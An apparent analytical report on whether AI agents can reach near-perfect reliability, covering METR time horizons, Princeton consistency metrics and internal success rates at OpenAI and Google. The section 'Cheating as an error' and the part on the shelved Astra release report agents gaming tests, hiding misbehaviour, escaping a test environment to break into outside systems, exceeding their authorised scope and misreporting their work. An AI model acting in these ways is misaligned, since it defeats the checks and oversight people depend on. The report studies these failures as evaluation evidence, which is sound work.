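Curves that agree at 80% can differ at much higher success rates. METR's alternative curves, corrected for noise in the task lengths, put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. Extending four of them to 99% gives horizons from about 40 seconds to 2 minutes. That threefold difference changes the estimated delay in reaching 99% success by about six months, a small part of the total delay.

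One of these four curves rules out 99.9% success at any task length. METR multiplied its predicted success rate by 0.995, so the model always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing, however easy the task. This hardly changes the 80% horizon, but a firm that needed 99.9% could not get it from longer horizons unless the 0.5% also fell.

METR's data can't rule out a ceiling on agents' success rates, because a curve with a ceiling predicted unseen results about as well as the ordinary one. The same scores are consistent with the optimists' claim that agents will reach every success rate after a delay and with the sceptics' claim that they will never reach some of them.

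METR took the 0.5% failure rate from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. A 99.5% ceiling on reliability would therefore not by itself make an AI less reliable than the employee it replaces. The ceiling would matter most in work where firms now reach 99.9% by having people check each other, because an AI's work would need to be checked too.

The evidence on whether such a floor would fall over time is indirect. The implied failure rate on 15-minute tasks dropped from 16% for o3 to 9% for Opus 4.6 and somewhere between 1.5% and 4.5% for Mythos Preview. If better models keep making fewer mistakes on easy tasks, the ceiling will rise. But METR calculates these rates from a curve fitted mainly to other tasks, and none of them is close to 0.5%, so a floor at that level would not show up in the scores so far.

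### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Measuring success at 99% directly would take many more tasks than METR has. Thomas Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 diverse tasks at each length, while METR's set has about 230 tasks for all lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. A simple calculation supports his estimate. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row, so a claim of 99% success at 95% confidence needs at least about 300 passes without a failure. A claim of 99.9% would need about 3,000.

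Repeating the same task is a poor substitute for testing more tasks. About two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon gave the same result each time, so running one task ten times reveals much less about other tasks than running ten tasks once each. The tasks also have to include the unusual cases that would make the agent fail in real use, and test designers will leave out cases they haven't thought of.

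Kwa's other condition, that almost none of the tasks be faulty, is also hard to meet. METR built its original set of 170 tasks carefully, but later removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, almost a third in total. The reason was generally that the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily cheat. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that gives only correct answers can't score much above 93%.

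METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, since current models reach 99% success only on short tasks. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them. The results would also depend more on how METR fits the curve.

The cost of timing people depends heavily on how long the tasks are. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at each of 300 ten-minute tasks would cost about $2,500, and most of the expense would be in writing and checking the tasks. At 160 hours a task, 300 attempts would cost at least $2.4 million, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

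Direct measurement is therefore feasible first on tasks of around ten minutes, which is Astra's estimated 99% horizon under the common β. Repeating that test on each new generation of models would show whether the error rate on easy tasks keeps falling or levels off near 0.5%. It would not show whether a model can complete month-long tasks 99% of the time, since testing that would require hundreds of such tasks.

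## Whether agents have become more consistent and predictable

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on ten-minute tasks may still get a job right one day and the same job wrong the next. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured how often this happens and whether the agent's own confidence gives any warning. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

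### Twelve metrics in four groups

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge a system by more than how often it works. Rabanser and colleagues found four recurring concerns in their standards: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with changed conditions (robustness), whether people can foresee its failures (predictability), and how much harm the failures do (safety). They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1 (higher is better). The last column shows the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, in late November 2026.

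| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Kinds of action | Whether successful runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Whether successful runs take them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay the same | 0.68–0.81 |
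| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Success when data formats change, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Success when the instructions are reworded, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed | 0.54–0.75 |
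| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

The Princeton group tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service worker, talks to a simulated customer, and passes only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

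Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The group then reworded the instructions in five ways, imitating how hurried people type, caused errors in about a fifth of tool calls, and changed details such as date formats. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model searched the record of its actions for broken rules.

Most agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. The agent with the lowest score for reworded instructions, 0.76, normally succeeded on 53% of tasks, which implies roughly 40% when users reworded their requests.

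### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the outcome consistency described earlier is

(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

The preprint reported scores from 30% to 75%, but its formula, which appears in an older copy of Princeton's *Methodology* page, contained a mistake that four readers pointed out. The formula gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same consistency score as one that succeeded three times. The old scores were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, so the higher range in the table is not evidence that agents became more consistent.

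Two agents on the tracker have almost the same accuracy, 50.3% and 49.9%, but outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs of the same task disagree is (1 − consistency)/2 × 5/4, or about 28% for the less consistent agent and 21% for the other. If a firm ran each job twice, both runs would succeed about 36% of the time with the less consistent agent and 40% with the other, a modest difference. Both runs would succeed 25% of the time for an agent with an even chance on every task, and 50% for one that always solved the same half.

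### Succeeding every time

The τ-bench paper introduced an older measure, pass^k, in 2024. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. An agent with an 80% chance on each attempt succeeds eight times in a row only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Pass@k is more lenient because it requires only one success in k attempts.

The 17% is calculated as if all tasks were equally hard for the agent. If it always solved the same 80% of tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would be 80%. Real agents fall between these two cases, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests, so pass^k can't be estimated well from a success rate alone.

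The nearest recent figures are OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled software does without seeing its source code. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. These are pass@k figures, but they also set upper and lower bounds on pass^4. The table assumes that the single-attempt and four-attempt figures come from the same runs.

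| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Attempts that failed on tasks the model never solved | 31.3% | 0.8% |
| Attempts that failed on tasks the model solved at least once | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| Possible range for pass^4 | 18–52% | 54–84% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from tasks that Sol failed every time. Failures on tasks that the model could do at least sometimes hardly changed as a share of all attempts, although they fell from 19% to 11% of the attempts at those tasks. Astra's pass^4 must be higher than Sol's, so consistency improved too. But almost all of Astra's remaining failures are on tasks it can sometimes do. Retrying removes most of these failures if a program can check the result, but otherwise the agent fails about one time in nine on tasks it is able to do. These results come from one test, run by the model's developer,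 in a field where Astra is especially strong.

### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

The value of abstention depends on how well an agent's confidence predicts its failures. The Brier score measures this:

1 − the average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Three agents on the tracker succeed on 79% or 80% of tasks and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. An agent with the same accuracy that claimed 80% confidence on every task would score about 0.84. For these three, the confidence ratings were worse than no information at all. Two agents with lower accuracy, 75% and 71%, did beat a constant guess, by about 0.03 each.

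Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The best agent on this measure scores 0.75, and the most accurate agent on the tracker scores only 0.54. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and its owner accepts the half of its results it rated most confidently and has people redo the rest. If the ratings of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, discrimination of 0.75 cuts the error rate in the accepted half from 20% to about 9%, while discrimination of 0.54 cuts it only to about 18%.

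Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Newer agents therefore estimate more accurately how often they fail, but on open-ended work they are no better at predicting which tasks they will fail, and firms need that information to check less of their work.

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objected that asking a model for its confidence is a poor method because the answer can depend on how the question is phrased. Rabanser and colleagues reply that customers of commercial models cannot see inside them and have no other practical method. That is a good reason to measure what customers get, but developers can see inside their models and might do better.

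### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

To track models over time, Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score. They keep safety separate because an average would hide the catastrophic behavior of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the reliability score rose only a little. The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

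The claim that the metrics are independent of accuracy is the weakest part of the study. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. On the tracker, the four agents with the highest outcome consistency are also the four most accurate. The agent with the fifth-highest outcome consistency is the least accurate, and it is consistent because it fails on 83% of tasks.

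Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect, that researchers keep writing harder tests, and that two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in consistency. These points hold for agents that succeed on 50% to 80% of tasks, as most of theirs do. But they don't show that consistency will keep lagging once agents pass 95%, because at that point it has to rise with accuracy.

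The reliability score also had less room to rise. Robustness makes up a third of it, and most agents were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. The 15 agents range from 0.69 to 0.87 on overall reliability and from 17% to 80% on accuracy, so a similar amount of real progress would look smaller on the reliability score.

Other objections are that two general-purpose tests may reveal little about performance in medicine or finance, and that the group ran each test with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The PREreview critic adds that equal weights suit few real uses, since a bank cares more about broken rules than about steady running costs, and that some metrics may overlap and so be counted twice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the narrow coverage and invite users to set their own weights. They chose their metrics before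 running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone using the study to judge current agents. In late November 2026, the newest models on the Princeton tracker were still GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, from April, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. The group has published nothing on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4. Its evidence for a lag therefore doesn't cover about the last six months, and the SRE-Bench results suggest that consistency improved in that time on at least one kind of work.

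### Cheating as an error

While revising the study, the Princeton group found that agents had often looked up GAIA answers online instead of working them out, and it closed the gaps that allowed this. An agent may look up the answers every time without stating anything false, so neither a hallucination rate nor a consistency score would show a fault. Nor would they show one if an agent finished its job but also did something unauthorised.

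In June, METR (2026) found that cheating could make a time horizon almost meaningless. It defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software, and its 50% horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

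| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range that its tasks can measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's usual rule makes the most sense for an employer, because a job done by forbidden means has to be done again.

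METR adds that the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating is especially harmful because it gets past automatic checks. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks and an automatic check catches 90% of ordinary errors. If all the failures are ordinary errors, 1% of tasks end in an undetected error. If a third of the failures are cheats that always pass the check, the figure rises to 4%. METR also reports that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which makes human review harder too.

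### The shelved Astra release

OpenAI said in September that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that OpenAI built after its agents left a test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sol, running without its safeguards, went beyond the permitted target in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour. These were OpenAI's own tests, and a perfect result in a scenario modelled on one known incident is weak evidence about situations that nobody has foreseen.

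Later that month OpenAI held back the update, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In November, nearly two months after shelving the update, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

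The case seems at first to support the view that reliability problems only cause delays. Two months is half a doubling at the four-month pace. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

But the two months are only the time OpenAI needed to produce a model it was willing to release, and the fault may have lasted longer. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the two faults OpenAI had named in GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how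 it behaves at work. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

Across these four models, overreach has not fallen steadily. It was frequent in Sol, much rarer in GPT-6 Astra, bad enough in GPT-6.1 to stop a release, and roughly back to the level of GPT-6 in GPT-6.2. Hallucination rates at OpenAI have been similarly irregular, which suggests that each new model needs fresh testing for overreach and may fail. That would mean recurring delays of weeks or months, but not a permanent limit on automation. Four models from one company, judged mostly by that company, are too little evidence to tell whether the delays are getting shorter.

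The restrictions that companies put on their agents may keep slowing automation after other reliability limits ease. If an agent oversteps its authority once in 1,000 tasks and each incident costs $100,000, the expected loss is $100 a task, as much as the human costs in the earlier example. A firm can reduce that loss without a better model by removing permissions. For example, it can stop an agent from sending payments, but then an employee has to send them.

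## Whether test results carry over to real work

A firm needs to know how often an agent will succeed at the firm's real work rather than on tests. There was little public evidence on this until September 2026, when OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its research staff give to agents. Google followed with a similar chart. At both companies, agents did far worse than forecasters had expected from test results on tasks of the same length.

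### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a success often still took some of a researcher's time.

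OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports the share of tasks that agents finished without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise in coding agents' estimated success rates, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign.

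Some of the rise in agents' success rate may well come from changes in the tasks researchers assigned. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running finished models). In a rough calculation that holds both rates constant all year, the overall rate still rises from 25% to 46% if researchers go from assigning only inference code to assigning monitoring 39% of the time. That would be a very large shift in seven months, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But in January most of the agents' output at OpenAI was research and infrastructure code, and OpenAI reported notable growth since then in technical help and monitoring, two kinds of work at which agents do best. However, researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have pushed success rates down.

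Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers evidently found the agents' help good enough to stop asking people, though some may have accepted wrong answers without noticing.

The classifier could err in the same way. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also removes tasks that are hard to judge, and agents may do worse on those. On the other hand, the November figures don't count work as a success if a person completed it after a short correction, even though the agent may still have saved hours.

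### Success by kind of work

The next table lists success rates without human intervention from 1 August to 18 October. Most come from OpenAI and TechRadar, but the rates for technical questions and for building training and evaluation environments come from a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may overlap with the narrower ones. The last column applies the first section's break-even rule, A + C < pH, to work that costs $100 for a person to do and $5 for an AI to attempt.

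| Kind of work | Success rate | Highest checking cost at which delegation saves money |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $74 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | $67 |
| Communication | 69% | $64 |
| Analysis | 58% | $53 |
| Research infrastructure | 43% | $38 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | $30 |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | $24 |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | $20 |

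Agents do best at work that mostly ends in a message for someone to read, and worst at software that has to run alongside other systems. Even the lowest success rate can save money when checking costs little. But none of the rates is close to the 99% that the unchecked AI in the first section needed when an undetected error cost $10,000. The rates also cover tasks of all lengths, so the differences may partly reflect monitoring jobs being shorter than coding jobs.

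By Anthropic's own index, the share of its AI research that Claude "led" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under a person's supervision. The Rundown AI points out that this differs from a success rate on delegated tasks, and that the ratings come partly from Claude itself. The index measures how much work Anthropic's staff delegate, and a company can delegate a lot of work that it still has to check.

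### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compared these internal figures with METR's time horizons. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google's chart was released with Gemini 4 Argon and covers a single period. Naam's OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

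For the test-based figure, he used the rule of thumb that links the 80% horizon to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives horizons of about 6 hours, 41 times as long as Google's, and about 9 hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Naam accepts that steady doubling would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take a little over two years. But he also found that the gap grew between June and October, which is more worrying for the optimists because a gap that keeps growing can't be treated as a fixed delay.

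Naam thinks the tests favor tidy tasks, since a program has to be able to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. In the passage Witkin quotes, METR itself says that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions and leaves less room for value judgements, that none of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

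### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length, which is the time a generally skilled programmer needs. An expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth of that time. OpenAI's researchers are experts in the work they delegate, so a task that takes one of them 16 minutes could count as up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold, which is about seven months of progress if task horizons double every four months.

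Naam knows about this correction but replies that the gaps are far larger than tenfold. The correction also can't explain why the gap is growing, unless OpenAI's staff have been getting steadily faster relative to METR's programmers.

Success "without intervention" is also a hard standard, because an agent that needs one answer counts as failing, even though a new employee wouldn't fail a job by asking one clarifying question halfway through. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's own researchers finish similar tasks without asking for help, so it is hard to say how far below a human standard 46% is.

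Others see rapid acceleration at the same companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before as a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. He quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Naam, writing later, reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to rising spending and other inputs.

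The two readings can both be right. An agent that completes a third of long tasks alone can speed up a team of experts, who discard its failures and start another attempt while they do something else. But it can't replace those experts. Naam's comparison is the more relevant evidence on whether reliability limits automation, because that depends on how much of the work still needs them.

His evidence also has an important gap because it includes little data from Anthropic, whose agents may do better or worse on real work than those of Google and OpenAI. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's charts, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to omit most of what its staff found most informative.

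### A curve through OpenAI's figures

METR's logistic curve can be used to compare OpenAI's March and October figures at more than one success rate. OpenAI's bands give only two points for each month, but that is enough to determine the curve's two parameters, h and β. The table treats the bands as tasks of three and six hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
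| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Steepness of the curve, β | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At these rates the 50% horizon doubles every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks that they had nearly always failed, while the failure rate that the curve implies for 15-minute tasks fell only from 22% to 18%.

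The argument that reliability will limit automation only temporarily assumed that β, which measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, would stay roughly constant. In these figures, β fell by a third in seven months, and the wait between reaching 50% and 80% success on tasks of a given length rose from two doublings of the task horizon to three. If the horizon doubles every five months, that wait is 15 months instead of 10.

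Barak suggests that the horizon on real work is the test horizon divided by a constant, which fits the data better at 50% success than at 80%. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tests is about 40 hours, it is about 17 times as long as the 141 minutes for real work at OpenAI. If test horizons doubled every four months, that ratio would have grown by only about a quarter since March, while the ratio at 80% would have grown more than two and a half times.

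Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably. If the true October rate on two-to-four-hour tasks were 43% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 6 minutes, and if it were 49%, the horizon would be 33 minutes. The same three-point error gives a range of about 4 to 25 minutes for March. These ranges overlap so much that the two bands alone can't show whether the 80% horizon grew slowly, quickly or not at all. The curves are also unreliable at 99%, where they give a horizon that shrank from half a minute to eight seconds.

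Naam's figure provides a check from shorter tasks. A curve through his estimate of 80% success at 16 minutes and 35% at six hours predicts 46% at three hours, the same rate OpenAI reports. The match is partly luck, since he raised his figure to allow for bad tasks and the band rates aren't adjusted that way. Still, his estimate and the two-band curve both imply slow growth at 80% success, and he had OpenAI's chart by task length to work from.

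### How uneven progress flattens the curve

OpenAI's success rates vary so much between kinds of work that a single curve for all of them may be misleading. For example, a firm might have equal numbers of two kinds of task, both with a β of 1, and agents might improve at only one of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First kind: 50% horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| First kind: 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
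| Second kind: 50% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Second kind: 80% horizon | about 4 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Both together: 50% horizon | 30 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Both together: 80% horizon | 6.5 minutes | 9 minutes |

The combined 50% horizon nearly triples while the combined 80% horizon grows by less than half, much as in OpenAI's data. Yet agents become no less reliable at any task. On the first kind of task, both horizons grow eightfold, as the optimists would predict. The combined 80% horizon grows slowly only because it includes work at which agents don't improve.

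If something like this happened at OpenAI, the figure of 16 or 17 minutes understates what agents can do on their best tasks and overstates what they can do on their worst. The firm in the example could give agents two-hour tasks of the kind they do best, with 80% success, provided it could identify those tasks beforehand. People would keep doing the tasks agents do worst, however quickly the average horizon grew, and the degree to which reliability limits automation would come to depend on how much of the economy consists of such tasks.

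OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work covers a single period, August to October, so it can't show whether some kinds improved much faster than others. A second breakdown in 2027 using the same categories would show that, and whether inference code, at 25%, is catching up.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR has begun to test models on work that can't be checked automatically. Kinniment and colleagues included several such tasks in their November update, and Newsroom America summarises an MIT Technology Review account of them. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

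The models are improving at this work, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be competent and still not worth METR's time to build. For an employer, whether the work is worth using matters more than whether it is competent.

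Training methods may explain why models' judgement lags. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Tests that a program can score therefore measure models on the kind of work this training suits best, so they would overstate ability elsewhere even if every task were realistic.

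Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, welcomed the more open-ended evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that expert scoring takes people's time and depends on their opinions, unlike the quick, repeatable measurement it replaces. METR usually runs several attempts at each task, so its staff have a lot to read, and the scores may change if different staff do the scoring.

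### When people judge the code

Software offers a more direct comparison, because the same piece of work can be checked both by automatic tests and by the people who would maintain it. METR made this comparison in August 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing solutions was ready to adopt as it stood, mostly because of missing tests, thin documentation or poor code quality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task.

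With those figures, an agent that scores 38% would barely break even. If a task costs $100 without the agent, an attempt costs $5 and a check costs $20, the firm pays $25 each time, plus about $33 for repairs in 38% of cases and the full $100 in the other 62%. The average is about $99.50, so the firm saves about 50 cents a task.

A larger study by METR, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, an automatic test built from real problem reports in open-source software. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for three projects. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted its estimate for the maintainers'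 inconsistency.

If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent that passed every test would succeed only 50% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Rejection rates are probably lower on easy tasks, so the real effect is milder. But rejections still shorten the horizons at high success rates far more than the 50% horizon, and OpenAI's figures show the same pattern.

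The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers routinely revise their work after review, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Newer models may have closed much of the gap or may have improved mainly at passing tests, and the study can't show which.

In a newer test in July, METR had AI agents work on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. He was judging ideas, not finished code, so the 70% isn't comparable with the acceptance rates above.

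Even in mathematics, where checking is strictest, experts have to withdraw some work. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI, which cites the project's revision history. OpenAI revised fourteen others that day and made further corrections later in the month. Corrections in mathematics usually take longer than a day, and errors inside a company are rarely as easy to count as these, which are on the public record.

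### Freelance projects and office tasks

Most of this evidence comes from software and AI research, where agents are strongest. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, covers a wider range. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and video animation. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

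The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. METR's curve for GPT-5 implies a success rate of at least 11% on tasks that average 29 hours, so the model did much worse on these projects than its time horizon would suggest. Many of the projects require drawings, 3D models or video, which METR's tasks rarely involve, so the difference partly reflects missing skills. The results are also for 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

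*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by the research group MIT FutureTech, found much higher success rates. Models attempted more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and workers in those jobs provided over 17,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, models produced acceptable work about half the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

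The MIT result is well above the 46% that OpenAI's newer agents reached a year later on tasks of similar length, but the two measure very different things. The MIT evaluators judged whether a written answer was at least minimally sufficient, while the OpenAI agents had to finish research work inside a company's systems without help. A worker who only reads an answer may also miss errors that would show up when it is used.

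Automation might arrive in two ways. In a crashing wave, AI suddenly becomes good at a small set of tasks, and in a rising tide it improves gradually at most tasks at once. MIT FutureTech found little sign of crashing waves. This finding counts against the two-kinds explanation of OpenAI's figures, at least for text-based office work, because the explanation depends on agents improving much faster at some tasks than at others.

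If the trend continues, the group expects models to succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, with near-perfect rates several years after that. A simple extrapolation gives a similar result. Success on three-to-four-hour tasks rose from 50% to about 65% in 15 months, and if the odds of success keep growing at that rate, it would reach 99% in about 2033. This is four years later than the estimate for METR's week-long tasks, which assumed that the horizon doubles every four months. The 2033 estimate also counts minimally sufficient work as a success, and a hospital or a bank would require higher quality.

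## What near-perfect reliability costs

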